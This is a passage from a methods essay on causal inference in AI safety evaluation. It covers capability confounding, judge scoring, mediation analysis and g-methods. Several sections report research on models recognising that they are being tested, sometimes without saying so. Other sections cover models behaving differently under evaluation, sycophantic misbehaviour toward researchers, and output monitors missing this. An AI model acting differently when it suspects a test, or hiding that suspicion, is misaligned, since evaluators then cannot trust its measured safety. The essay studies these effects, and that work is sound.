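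Sometimes the scoring formula reveals what a test measures. A model is well calibrated if it is right 90% of the time when it is 90% confident. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, is the sum of two terms:

Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

Here c is the model's stated confidence and p is how often it is right at that confidence. Suppose one model is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, while another is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the first term is zero for each. But their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24, where lower is better, because the second term is lower for the more accurate model. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between accuracy and calibration on MMLU when they measured calibration with the Brier score, and 0.20 when they used the square root of the first term alone.

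BBQ is a similar case. When the passage contains the answer, the questions test reading comprehension. Scores on these questions have a correlation of 0.77 with capability, compared with −0.37 when the passage doesn't contain the answer. A company that reports scores only for questions with the answer in the passage can present better reading comprehension as less bias.

A low correlation doesn't show that capability is irrelevant. Random error in a test weakens its correlation with everything else. If the true correlation is 0.6, the capability score has a reliability of 0.95 and the safety test a reliability of 0.4, the observed correlation will be about 0.6 × √(0.95 × 0.4) = 0.37, which Ren and colleagues would count as low because it is under 0.40. Capability can also have opposing effects that cancel out, for example if more capable models are better both at spotting a harmful request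 and at following a complicated jailbreak.

### Answers that are neither safe nor harmful

Weak models can fail a safety test by writing nonsense, and the correlation between safety and capability then depends on how evaluators score the nonsense. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) encountered this in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* when they fine-tuned four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on harmless data. They compared each model with the version before fine-tuning, so differences between base models could not affect the result. The safety test had 1,840 questions, and Llama Guard 3, a model that labels harmful content, judged the answers.

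Two of the five training sets required answers that were a single letter or a yes or no. Some models trained on them also answered the safety questions with a single character. Llama Guard labelled many of these replies from one Qwen model unsafe, and the model's harmfulness rate rose as its writing became less coherent. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that the judge scored a lack of capability as a lack of safety. Even for a training set with ordinary written answers, Llama Guard's verdicts did not match those of a second judge that checked for refusals, so the apparent effect of fine-tuning depended on the judge.

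Shaik, Li and Luo (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, found a related problem in 26 released models with up to 4 billion parameters. Their judges gave 1 for a safe answer, 0 for a harmful one and 0.5 for an ambiguous or irrelevant one. Across the benchmarks, 0.5 was the most common score, and it was more common on prompts where the models' replies were less coherent and less relevant. These are correlations, and no human labels show how many of the unclear replies were harmful. But the same replies produced substantially different model rankings depending on how the unclear ones were treated.

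In a hypothetical case, a weak model refuses 30% of harmful requests, complies with 30% and answers the other 40% with nonsense. A stronger model refuses 60% and complies with 40%.

| Treatment of nonsense | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Half credit | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Count as safe | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Count as unsafe | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Discard | 0.50 | 0.60 |

An analyst could therefore report either that safety rises with capability or that it falls, just by changing this rule. It is better to publish the rates of refusal, compliance and nonsense separately. Here the separate rates show that the weak model does less harm but also refuses less often.

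### How many capabilities there are

Ren and colleagues reduced capability to one number, which may combine several skills that affect safety differently. Factor analysis looks for a few unobserved variables that could produce the correlations between many tests. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. All three rose with model size, but models trained to follow instructions were better at reasoning and worse at language modelling, a difference that one overall score would hide. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found one factor that accounted for 75% of the variance.

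A dominant factor of this kind may largely reflect model size, as Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues. People have no equivalent of a parameter count, so the methods that psychologists developed for them leave it out. Kearns's structured capabilities model puts size first:

model size → capabilities → benchmark scores, with measurement error

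This version no longer produces the dominant factor when fitted to results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. It also predicts scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than an approach based on scaling laws, the regular improvement of models with size and data. The better predictions are a good reason to separate size from capability, but they don't establish that size causes the capabilities. Kearns assumed that it does before fitting the model, and larger models on a leaderboard may also have different developers and training data.

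### Looking for a causal order among capabilities

Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, tried to find out which capabilities affect which others. They used causal representation learning, a set of methods for inferring unobserved variables and the causal relationships between them. The data covered more than 1,500 models and six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard. A strong base model raises every capability at once, so they treated the base model as a confounder and analysed the fine-tuned versions of each base separately.

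The method rests on two assumptions. Within the fine-tunes of one base model, each capability is a weighted sum of the capabilities before it plus a disturbance of its own:

zᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼᵢ zⱼ + εᵢ

Here zᵢ is a capability, the sum covers the capabilities that affect it, and the disturbances εᵢ are independent of one another. The weights can differ between base models. The other assumption is that benchmark scores are linear mixtures of the capabilities, with the same mixture for every base model. Some matrix H then converts the scores x into capabilities, z = Hx.

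Jin and colleagues recover H in four steps:

1. For each base model k, they apply independent component analysis, which finds the combinations of scores that are statistically independent. This gives a matrix Mₖ that converts scores into disturbances, but with its rows in an unknown order.
2. If the rows are in causal order, Mₖ equals BₖH, where Bₖ contains the weights for base model k and has only zeros above its diagonal. Row 1 of Mₖ is then a multiple of row 1 of H, row 2 combines the first two rows of H, and so on.
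3. They remove from each row the part that points in the direction of earlier rows. If the order is right, what is left of a given row should point in the same direction for every base model.
4. They try all possible orders and keep the one for which the directions agree best.

The method found three factors when applied to fine-tunes of two Llama and two Qwen base models. The first was related mainly to general reasoning, the second to following instructions and the third to advanced mathematics. The causal arrows pointed from the first factor to the second and from the second to the third.

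The scores don't fully determine these arrows, because different versions of the factors fit equally well. For example, suppose the second capability, z₂, equals 0.5z₁ + ε₂ among fine-tunes of one base model and 0.8z₁ + ε₂ among fine-tunes of another. An analyst could redefine the second capability as z₂ − 0.5z₁. The arrow from z₁ to the second capability would then vanish for the first base model and shrink to 0.3 for the other, while every benchmark score stayed the same. If the assumptions hold, the data determine the order of the factors but not exactly what the later ones are or how strongly the earlier ones affect them.

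The order also depends on the method's assumptions. Independent component analysis requires that at most one disturbance follow a normal distribution. The base models must differ in their weights, or several orders will fit equally well. The most doubtful assumption is that the disturbances are independent. Someone who fine-tunes a model to be a good assistant may add both instruction data and mathematics data, which gives the two capabilities a common cause even among models with the same base. Unlike Kearns's model, the method has no separate term for measurement error.

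When Jin and colleagues added two smaller base models, the second and third factors stayed much the same, but the first became a trade-off between general reasoning and following instructions. They therefore consider the link from following instructions to mathematics more robust than the link from reasoning to following instructions. They also tested the link to mathematics by fine-tuning three models on about 500 instruction-following examples, and scores on hard mathematics problems rose. But they suggest that some improvements of this kind may come from following the test's instructions better, not from better mathematics. If so, following instructions partly affects the test score directly, rather than through mathematical skill.

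None of the six benchmarks measures safety. Researchers could add safety scores, but the assumption of linear mixtures would be harder to defend, because refusals depend on a model's disposition as well as its skills.

### Designs that remove some of the confounding

Researchers can estimate the effect of capability on safety with better methods than a simple correlation across all released models. König and colleagues observe that studies of large models have made surprisingly little use of the methods other fields developed for observational data. The right method depends on what researchers know about how the models differ.

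Comparing fine-tunes of one base model removes differences in architecture and original training data. The comparison fails if the people who added a skill also changed the safety training. For example, hobbyists who want an unrestricted coding assistant may add programming data and remove refusals in the same step, which would make programming skill look dangerous. The comparison also fails if fine-tuning damages the model's ability to answer the safety questions at all, as it did for Vishnubhotla and colleagues.

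Checkpoints are saved versions of a model from successive points in one training run. They share a developer, a base model and a training plan, but they differ in everything that training changes. Comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of capability if something else in training also changes safety behaviour, such as a batch of refusal examples late in the run. The result also depends on which checkpoints are compared. In the experiments by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, harmfulness generally rose during the first two passes through the training data and fell later, while accuracy on the training task kept improving for nearly all models.

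Researchers can use a difference-in-differences design when two similar training runs are available and only one adds a new skill at some stage. They compare how much the safety score changes in each run over that stage. If the score falls by 6 points in the run that adds the skill and by 2 in the other, the estimated effect of the skill is −4 points. The estimate is wrong if the two runs' scores would have changed by different amounts without the new skill.

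Researchers can compare models from different developers by pairing each highly capable model with a less capable one of the same size, release date and type of safety training, then averaging the differences in safety. This fails if the models in a pair differ in something unrecorded that affects both capability and safety scores, such as test exposure. It is also impossible where no partner exists. If every highly capable model is recent, researchers have no older one to compare it with to measure the effect of release date. Matching on more characteristics makes each pair more alike but leaves more models without a partner.

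An instrumental variable changes capability, has no common cause with safety and affects safety only through capability. With a yes-or-no instrument, the estimate is

Effect per point of capability = difference in safety scores / difference in capability scores

Suppose power failures cut short a random selection of otherwise similar training runs. If the affected models score 5 points lower on capability and 2 points lower on safety, the estimated effect is 0.4 points of safety per point of capability. The estimate is invalid if the shortened runs also skipped some safety training, because the power failures would then affect safety in a way other than by lowering capability. It is very unstable if the power failures barely changed capability, because the calculation divides by a number close to zero. Even a sound estimate applies only to capability gained through longer training.

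Training compute may be a poor instrument for capability, even though it clearly raises capability and researchers can often estimate it. Developers with more compute may also spend more on safety, so compute and safety would have a common cause.

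## When the order of causes is unknown

A single run can contain several possible mediators, and evaluators often don't know which affects which. For example, models that reason before they answer seem to recognise tests more often. Longer reasoning may give a model more chances to notice that a scenario is artificial. But a model may also recognise the test first, then reason for longer because it considers what the testers want. A developer could reduce recognition by shortening the reasoning in the first case, but not in the second.

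Some evidence supports each direction. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of each of three models, one that reasons before answering and one that doesn't. Although the system prompt said the model was helping a real user, the reasoning versions concluded more often that they were being evaluated, by 9.3 to 30.8 percentage points. However, the two versions of each model were also trained differently, which could explain the gap.

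*Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?* (Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on the same tasks written in the style of an exam and of ordinary use. The exam style lengthened the model's reasoning by hundreds of characters, and sometimes by more than a thousand. But the exam-style prompts also asked the model to show its work, which could lengthen its reasoning even if it didn't recognise that it was being tested.

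Sycophancy may be an effect of recognising a test or a cause of it. Baek and colleagues suggest that a model that recognises a test may misbehave to give safety researchers an interesting result, which would make sycophancy the effect. But when they fine-tuned models to be more sycophantic, the models became more sensitive to signs of a test, which suggests that sycophancy affects recognition. The order is also uncertain in Srinivasan and colleagues' study of agent teams. Their regression adds testing, discovery and fixing in that sequence, but an agent that discovers harm may then run more tests.

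### Why opposite arrows can fit the same data

Suppose evaluators record these results from 100 runs (the numbers are invented):

| | Long reasoning | Short reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the test | 30 | 10 |
| Did not recognise it | 20 | 40 |

One analyst assumes that recognising the test affects the length of reasoning. On this account, models recognise the test in 40% of runs, and recognition raises the chance of long reasoning from 33% to 75%. Another analyst assumes that the length of reasoning affects recognition. On this account, reasoning is long in 50% of runs, and long reasoning raises the chance of recognition from 20% to 60%. Both accounts predict the four counts in the table. More runs would make the percentages more precise but wouldn't show which account is right.

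Statisticians call two causal diagrams Markov equivalent if they imply the same pattern of independence between variables. *Estimating high-dimensional intervention effects from observational data* (Maathuis, Kalisch and Bühlmann, 2009) states that two diagrams are equivalent exactly when they have the same skeleton and the same v-structures. Two diagrams have the same skeleton if their arrows join the same pairs of variables, whichever way the arrows point. A v-structure is a collider whose two causes have no arrow between them.

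The diagrams X → Y → Z, X ← Y ← Z and X ← Y → Z are equivalent because in each, X and Z are related overall but not among cases with the same Y. In X → Y ← Z, Y is a collider, so X and Z are related only among cases with the same Y. An analyst who sees that pattern can tell which way the arrows point.

In a typical evaluation, elicitation affects both mediators, the mediators are related to each other, and all three affect the outcome. An arrow therefore connects every pair of variables, so the diagram has no v-structures. Evaluators know that elicitation comes first because they assigned it, and they may be confident that the outcome comes last. But reversing the arrow between the mediators doesn't change how well the model fits the data.

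### The same numbers under both orders

The direction of that arrow can change the answer considerably. In another invented example, strong elicitation raises mediator A by 0.4 and mediator B by 0.5. Among runs with the same elicitation, A and B each have a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.5. The outcome is

Y = 0.1T + 0.3A + 0.6B + noise

where T is 1 for strong elicitation and 0 for weak. We assume that no unrecorded factor affects both a mediator and the outcome. The total effect is 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.52, of which 0.10 is direct and 0.42 is indirect.

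If A causes B, each unit of A adds 0.5 to B. Elicitation then raises B by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 through A, and by the remaining 0.30 without A. If B causes A, elicitation raises A by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 through B, and by the remaining 0.15 without B. Multiplying the effects along each path gives these results:

| Path | If A causes B | If B causes A |
|---|---|---|
| T → A → Y | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.045 |
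| T → B → Y | 0.30 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 |
| T → A → B → Y | 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.12 | none |
| T → B → A → Y | none | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.075 |
| **All indirect paths** | **0.42** | **0.42** |
| All paths through A | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| All paths through B | 0.30 | 0.375 |

Therefore, either 46% or 23% of the total effect passes through A. The last two rows add up to more than 0.42 because each includes the path through both mediators.

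The mediators may also be related because they share a hidden cause, such as how artificial the task is, while neither affects the other. In that case, 0.12 passes through A and 0.30 through B. We can calculate these figures only because the example is linear and has no interactions. *Causal mediation analysis in presence of multiple mediators uncausally related* (2018) shows that, in general, observed data alone do not determine the separate indirect effects when mediators share a hidden cause.

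Analysts often avoid the question of order by studying one mediator at a time, which makes the problem worse. Regressing the outcome on elicitation and A alone gives A a coefficient of 0.6 and an indirect effect of 0.24. The same analysis with B alone gives an indirect effect of 0.375. The two indirect effects sum to 0.615, more than the total effect. Each figure is right only if its mediator causes the other.

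### Estimates that do not need the order

Evaluators can treat A and B as one block and report only the joint indirect effect of 0.42. This effect covers every path through A, B or both, and it is the same in both columns of the table. It also holds if A and B share a hidden cause, provided that cause does not affect the outcome except through A and B. However, a developer can't use the joint effect to decide which mediator to work on. *Applied causal inference methods for sequential mediators* notes that the joint effect also becomes harder to estimate as researchers add mediators.

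Interventional effects measure the effect through each mediator separately. *Heterogeneous Indirect Effects for Multiple Mediators using Interventional Effect Models* (2019) explains that researchers can estimate them without knowing which mediator affects which, even when the mediators share hidden causes. In a linear model without interactions, the effect through a mediator is elicitation's effect on that mediator multiplied by the mediator's coefficient in the full outcome equation. This gives 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 for A and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 for B, whichever comes first.

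The order of causes changes what the figures mean, but not the figures themselves. *Adaptive Bootstrap Tests for Composite Null Hypotheses in the Mediation Pathway Analysis* (2023) explains that an interventional effect includes every route from the treatment to a mediator, followed by that mediator's direct step to the outcome. If A causes B, the path T → A → B → Y counts towards B. An engineer who prevented elicitation from raising A would then lower the outcome by 0.24, which is twice the interventional effect for A. Interventional effects are therefore a poor guide to the result of fixing one mediator unless evaluators know that it does not affect the others.

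### Reporting every order

Evaluators can also publish the results for every order they consider plausible, as in the table above. This is manageable with two mediators, but three mediators have six possible orders and five have 120. A list of orders leaves out causal diagrams in which mediators share a hidden cause.

When causes interact, there can be many ways to divide the total effect among them, even if their order is known. Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues (2014), in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, studied two mediators in a known order. There are four paths from treatment to outcome: through neither mediator, through only the earlier one, through only the later one, and through both. The effect along each path has eight versions, because researchers can set each of the other three paths to its treated or untreated state. Exactly 24 combinations of these versions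 add up to the total effect. If there are no interactions, as in the linear example, all 24 give the same effect for each path.

Daniel and colleagues applied this to 1,275 Russian men to study how heavy drinking raises blood pressure. Their mediators were body mass index and GGT, a liver enzyme. The total effect was 7.63 mmHg, and the choice of version hardly changed the part through GGT alone, which was always between 2.85 and 3.10 mmHg. But they already knew that body mass index affects GGT and not the reverse. They consider doubt about that order a further difficulty beyond the scope of their paper.

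The order also determines which effects researchers can estimate. If A causes B, then elicitation changes A, and A then affects both B and the outcome. Estimating natural effects through B therefore requires a further assumption about the form of the model, as De Stavola, Daniel and colleagues note in *Mediation Analysis With Intermediate Confounding* (2014). If B causes A, the same is true of estimating natural effects through A.

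### Bounds over all equivalent diagrams

Maathuis and colleagues developed a method for cases in which researchers don't know the diagram at all. It has three steps:

1. Estimate from the data which diagrams are possible, meaning the whole set of equivalent ones.
2. For each diagram, regress the outcome on the variable of interest and its direct causes in that diagram. The variable's coefficient is its total effect on the outcome.
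3. Collect the results. The smallest absolute value is a lower bound on the size of the effect.

In the worked example, A's effect on the outcome is 0.6 if A causes B, because elicitation is then A's only direct cause. It is 0.3 if B causes A, because the regression then also includes B. *Inference for Individual Mediation Effects and Interventional Effects* (Chakrabortty, Nandy and Li, 2018) extends the method to mediation by multiplying each result by the treatment's effect on the mediator. The part of the effect through A is then either 0.24 or 0.12, and the part through B is either 0.30 or 0.375, as in the table.

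These ranges can be enough for a decision. In either order, both mediators matter and more of the effect passes through B than through A, so a developer who can work on only one could start with B. Chakrabortty and colleagues summarise the possible values by their average, which seems less useful here because the average for A, 0.18, is wrong under both orders.

The bounds are sometimes too wide to help. If A had no direct effect on the outcome, the part through A would be 0.12 if A causes B and zero if B causes A. The bounds also require no hidden common causes or loops, and the regressions assume linear relationships. Maathuis and colleagues used the method to decide which genes to test first for an effect on vitamin production in a bacterium. Evaluators could similarly use it to choose which mediator to vary in an experiment.

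### Discovery algorithms

Causal discovery algorithms try to infer the diagram from data. The PC algorithm, which Maathuis and colleagues use for their first step, begins with a link between every pair of variables. It removes a link if the two variables are independent, either overall or among cases with the same values of some other variables. It then looks for v-structures and gives the links in them a direction. Finally, if one direction for a remaining link would create a loop or a new v-structure, it gives that link the opposite direction.

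PC assumes no loops and no hidden common causes. It also assumes faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only because of missing arrows, not because effects cancel. For example, if elicitation raised B by 0.2 through A and lowered it by 0.2 directly, elicitation and B would look unrelated, and PC would wrongly remove the link between them. Small samples cause similar errors because a weak relationship can look like independence. In the worked example, PC would correctly keep every link but would leave the one between A and B without a direction.

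The Fast Causal Inference (FCI) algorithm allows for hidden common causes, but it still assumes faithfulness and usually yields fewer conclusions. In the example, it could not distinguish between A causing B, B causing A and a hidden factor causing both.

LiNGAM (linear non-Gaussian acyclic model) can sometimes determine a causal direction that PC can't. It assumes linear relationships, no loops, no hidden common causes, and non-normal noise. Under these assumptions, prediction errors are independent of the predictor only when the analyst predicts the effect from the cause. Suppose A is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and B equals A plus separate noise that is also +1 or −1 with equal probability. When the analyst predicts B from A, the error is equally likely to be +1 or −1 whatever the value of A. When the analyst predicts A from B, the error is zero if B is 2 or −2, but +1 or −1 if B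 is 0.

If the noise were normally distributed, the errors would look unrelated to the predictor in both directions, so LiNGAM could not identify the right one. A hidden common cause could also make LiNGAM return a direction when neither mediator affects the other. Linearity is a poor assumption for yes-or-no results, such as whether a model recognised a test. Discovery algorithms are therefore better used to suggest experiments than to settle the order of mediators.

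### What the order of a transcript can settle

Sometimes the timing of events shows the order of causes without any statistics. *Applied causal inference methods for sequential mediators* gives the example of breastfeeding in a child's first year and diet after that year, where the diet can't have caused the breastfeeding. An agent's transcript gives similar evidence about visible actions, because a file edit at step 12 can't have caused a test at step 5.

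Checking whether longer chains of reasoning mention a test more often is much less informative, because longer chains have more chances to mention one. If every paragraph had a 2% chance of mentioning a test, a mention would appear in 18% of ten-paragraph chains and 55% of forty-paragraph chains. Chains with a mention would be longer on average even if mentions never prolonged the reasoning. Evaluators should instead compare chains that have reached the same paragraph, and measure how much longer they continue with and without a mention there. Even then, something about the task could cause both the mention and the extra length.

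A transcript also shows when a model wrote that it recognised a test, which may be long after it did so. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for an internal signal at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They used 16 pairs of prompts, which told the model it was talking either to a real user or to an AI evaluator, to find the direction in its internal activity that separates the two. They then used this direction to classify new prompts in six open models. At the best layer of each model, a random test prompt scored as more test-like than a random user prompt more than 70% of the time.

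In at least 93.9% of each model's answers, a judge model found no sign that the model recognized it was being tested. The judge's scores were also barely correlated with the internal signal, with correlations below 0.19 in every model and layer. Written mentions of testing are therefore an unreliable guide to when the internal signal appeared.

However, the early signal doesn't prove that models recognise tests before they reason. The test prompts came from an honesty benchmark and the user prompts from real conversations, so the signal may partly reflect differences in subject or format. But Heidari and colleagues found that pushing a model's activity towards the "evaluation" end of the direction made it write more about being evaluated, which suggests that the direction is related to recognising tests.

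Models may also recognise that they are being tested and act on that without writing it down. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that most of the open models it tested on scenarios about agent misbehaviour almost never wrote that they were being tested. It warns that monitoring a model's output would miss any recognition the model does not express.

The same problem affects other reasons a model gives. Ahmed and colleagues cite several studies in which the written steps justified an answer the model had reached on other grounds. The explanation comes before the answer in the transcript, even though the decision came first. Evaluators can check for this by stopping the reasoning at different points and asking for an answer. If the model gives the same answer before it writes the explanation, the explanation is unlikely to have produced it.

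### Randomising one mediator

An experiment can settle the order if evaluators can change one mediator without directly changing anything else. In the worked example, suppose they raise A by one unit in a random half of runs. If A causes B, B rises by 0.5 and the outcome by 0.6. If A does not cause B, B stays the same and the outcome rises by only 0.3. In that second case, the part of the effect through A is 0.12, whether B causes A or a hidden factor causes both. The part through B could be 0.375 or 0.30, so evaluators would need to randomise B as well to tell which.

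To test whether reasoning length affects recognition, evaluators could stop the same model's reasoning after a randomly chosen number of tokens, then measure recognition with the internal signal. This would remove the differences in training that complicate the comparison by Baek and colleagues. Evaluators could also test whether recognition affects reasoning length by inserting a sentence near the start of the reasoning that says the task looks like a test, then measuring how much the model writes afterwards. They should use a neutral sentence of similar length as a control.

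The wording of the inserted sentence may matter. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* distinguishes reasoning that treats a prompt as a test of the model's ability from reasoning that treats it as a test of the model's limits. Qwen3-32B's compliance rate was 24 to 46 percentage points higher when it interpreted the prompt as a test of ability. Inserting sentences that expressed these interpretations into the reasoning shifted compliance in the predicted direction in 10 of 11 cases. Recognition that a prompt is a test may therefore be at least two mediators, and the results of an experiment on one may not apply to the other.

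An intervention that changes recognition inside the network can also affect the outcome directly. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), suppressing neurons linked to written recognition also reduced refusals. A further intervention partly restored refusals while written recognition remained suppressed, so at least some of the fall in refusals probably did not depend on written recognition. Length and recognition may also affect each other, in which case the diagram contains a loop and no single order is correct.

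### When the parts do not add up

Researchers who study the inside of a neural network usually know the order of its components. As Mueller and colleagues note, a component can affect only those that come later in the computation. But even when the order is known, the components' individual effects may not add up to their joint effect.

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) examine activation patching, which gives one internal component the value it had on another input. They prove that the most common version measures the effect through that component (the pure indirect effect) plus the mediated interaction, which depends on what the rest of the model is doing. These are two of the four parts in VanderWeele's decomposition.

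One test used GPT-2 small, an old and simple language model, on sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave the bag to", which the model should continue with "Anna". The test measured the logit difference, which shows how strongly the model prefers the correct name. One attention head, a component that moves information between words, had a pure indirect effect of 2.575 and an interaction of −2.281. Its activation patching score was only 0.294, so the head ranked first by pure indirect effect but twelfth by activation patching.

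Groups of heads also failed to add up. Earlier research had identified 26 of the model's 144 heads as the circuit for this task. Vaidvanathan and colleagues replaced the activity of different groups with values from a prompt in which no name was repeated:

| Heads replaced | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 heads in the circuit | 4.75 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

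Replacing all the heads lowered the score less than replacing the circuit alone. If the effects were additive, replacing them all would have lowered it by 6.19. The other 118 heads help the model when the circuit is working but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is not, so no single figure describes their effect in both situations.

The size of the interactions depends on which inputs researchers compare. When the replacement prompt only swapped the two names, rankings of GPT-2 small's heads with and without the interaction had a correlation of 0.92. With the prompts that repeated no name, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium. Small input changes therefore make it more reasonable to treat the parts as separate, but they may miss components that matter only when the input changes more.

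Agent behaviours could interact in the same way. An agent that can't run tests may read its code more carefully, so blocking only testing would understate how much testing contributes to safety. Evaluators can check for this by blocking testing and careful reading separately, then together. If the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects, they should report the difference as an interaction instead of attributing it to either behaviour.

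## When outcomes feed back into their causes

Whether a model recognizes a test and how long it reasons form a feedback loop if each affects the other. Loops also occur between the steps of one run, between attempts in one evaluation, and between versions of a model.

Within a run, an agent acts, sees the result and acts again. In Srinivasan and colleagues' sepsis task, for example, a test could lead the agents to change their program and then run another test.

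Within an evaluation, a disappointing score leads to better elicitation and another attempt. For example, after GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI changed two harness settings and tested the model again. Some software automates the search for better prompts. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) studies programs that generate candidate prompts, score them on benchmark questions and then refine or choose among them.

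Test results influence how developers train the next model, and that model's scores influence which tests researchers write next. König and colleagues cite evidence that developers increasingly tune training data to benchmark tasks. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis of 60 benchmarks, 29 of which had largely stopped distinguishing the best models from one another. This had happened to 42.9% of the benchmarks less than two years old, so researchers often need replacements quickly. These examples mostly concern capability. Published safety scores create similar incentives, but there is less evidence about them.

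### Unrolling a loop over time

A loop disappears from the diagram when each variable gets a separate copy for each point in time. The loop between testing and faults becomes a chain:

first test → fault after round one → second test → final harm

Another arrow runs from the fault to the final harm, because a faulty draft is more likely to become a harmful program. Medicine has many such loops. Before 2016, doctors began HIV treatment only when a patient's count of CD4 immune cells fell below a threshold, and the treatment then raised the count. *Causal estimation of time-varying treatments in observational studies* shows this process in a diagram without cycles.

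Unrolling makes the order clear, but the analysis is still difficult. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* explains that an earlier outcome can be both a mediator for the later outcome and a confounder of the later exposure. The fault is a mediator because the first test reduces harm by preventing faults, and it is a confounder because it makes both a second test and a harmful program more likely.

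### A two-step agent run

In this invented example, agents write a program in two rounds, and evaluators record 2,000 runs. In a randomly chosen half of the runs, software tests the draft during the first round and the agent fixes any faults the test finds. After the first round of every run, a monitor tells the agent whether the draft has a serious fault. The agent then decides whether to run a test in the second round.

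| First test | Fault after round one | Second test | Runs | Harmful programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 320 | 64 (20%) |
| No | No | Yes | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| No | Yes | No | 120 | 72 (60%) |
| No | Yes | Yes | 480 | 240 (50%) |
| Yes | No | No | 560 | 112 (20%) |
| Yes | No | Yes | 140 | 14 (10%) |
| Yes | Yes | No | 60 | 36 (60%) |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 240 | 120 (50%) |

Evaluators want to know how much harm would fall if agents tested in both rounds instead of neither. Comparing the two groups of runs directly makes testing look dangerous, because agents ran the second test in 80% of runs with a fault but only 20% of runs without one. The program was harmful in 35.3% of the 380 runs with both tests and in 30.9% of the 440 runs with neither.

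A regression that adjusts for the fault corrects this error but introduces another. Among runs with the same fault status, the second test lowers harm by ten points and the first test makes no difference, so the two tests together appear to lower harm by ten points. But the first test also cut the share of drafts with a fault from 60% to 30%, and the regression leaves out the benefit of that reduction. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* gives this as one of two reasons why ordinary adjustment fails, the other being collider bias.

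Collider bias arises here if some tasks are harder in a way nobody recorded. Suppose half the tasks are hard. Without the first test, faults appear in 90% of hard tasks and 30% of easy ones. With it, they appear in 50% and 10%. Hard tasks make up 75% of faulty drafts without the first test and 83% with it. Among fault-free drafts, they make up 12.5% without the test and 36% with it. If hard tasks add 20 points of harm whatever the agent does, the first test will appear to raise harm by about two points among faulty drafts and five among fault-free drafts.

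### The g-formula and marginal structural models

James Robins developed a family of techniques, called g-methods, for this kind of feedback. The g-formula calculates the average outcome if every run followed the same plan:

E[Y(a₀, a₁)] = Σ E[Y | a₀, z, a₁] × P(Z = z | a₀), summed over the values of z

Here a₀ and a₁ are the testing decisions in the two rounds, and Z is the fault. The first term compares runs with the same fault status, which adjusts for the confounding. The second term uses the faults that would occur under the chosen first decision, so the estimate still includes the benefit of preventing faults.

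With tests in both rounds, the rate of harmful programs would be 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.22. With tests in neither round, it would be 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.60 = 0.44. Testing twice therefore prevents 22 harmful programs per hundred runs, more than double the regression's estimate. The g-formula also removes the collider bias, because averaging over drafts with and without a fault returns the share of hard tasks to 50% in both halves of the experiment.

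The g-formula can evaluate rules as well as fixed plans. If agents always ran the first test but repeated it only after a fault, harm would be 0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.29. This rule may be a good compromise when tests are expensive, since only 30% of runs would need a second test. The *gfoRmula* package estimates the effects of such rules with regression models, which analysts need when there are too many variables for a table.

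It also gives the controlled direct effect of the first test. If evaluators blocked the second test in every run, the first would lower harm from 44% to 32% (0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.60), a reduction of 12 percentage points. When agents can choose whether to run the second test, the total effect of the first is a reduction of 10.2 points, from 38.4% to 28.2%. The total effect is smaller because agents skip the second test more often when the first has prevented a fault.

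A marginal structural model describes how the average outcome depends on the plan, and analysts can estimate it by weighting the runs instead of predicting faults. Each run's weight is one divided by the probability of the agent's second decision, given whether the run had a fault. Agents skip the second test in 20% of runs with a fault, so those runs get a weight of 1/0.2 = 5. Without a fault, agents skip it 80% of the time, so the weight is 1.25. Among runs with no tests, the 120 with a fault count as 600, and the 320 without one count as 400. The weighted harm is (72 × 5 + 64 × 1.25)/1,000 = 0.44, the same as before. In the weighted data, the second test is no more common after a fault than without one.

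*An Introduction to G Methods* (Naimi, Cole and Kennedy, 2017) works through a similar example with a million hypothetical HIV patients. A crude comparison suggests that always treating patients, rather than never treating them, raises the CD4 count by 60.9 cells/mm³. Adjusting for viral load reduces the estimate to 42.6. The g-formula, the weighted model and a third method, g-estimation, all give 50.0. G-estimation looks for the effect sizes that would leave the outcome unrelated to the treatment decisions once the treatments' effects are subtracted from it. Its advantage is that it can show how a treatment's effect varies with the patient's condition at the time.

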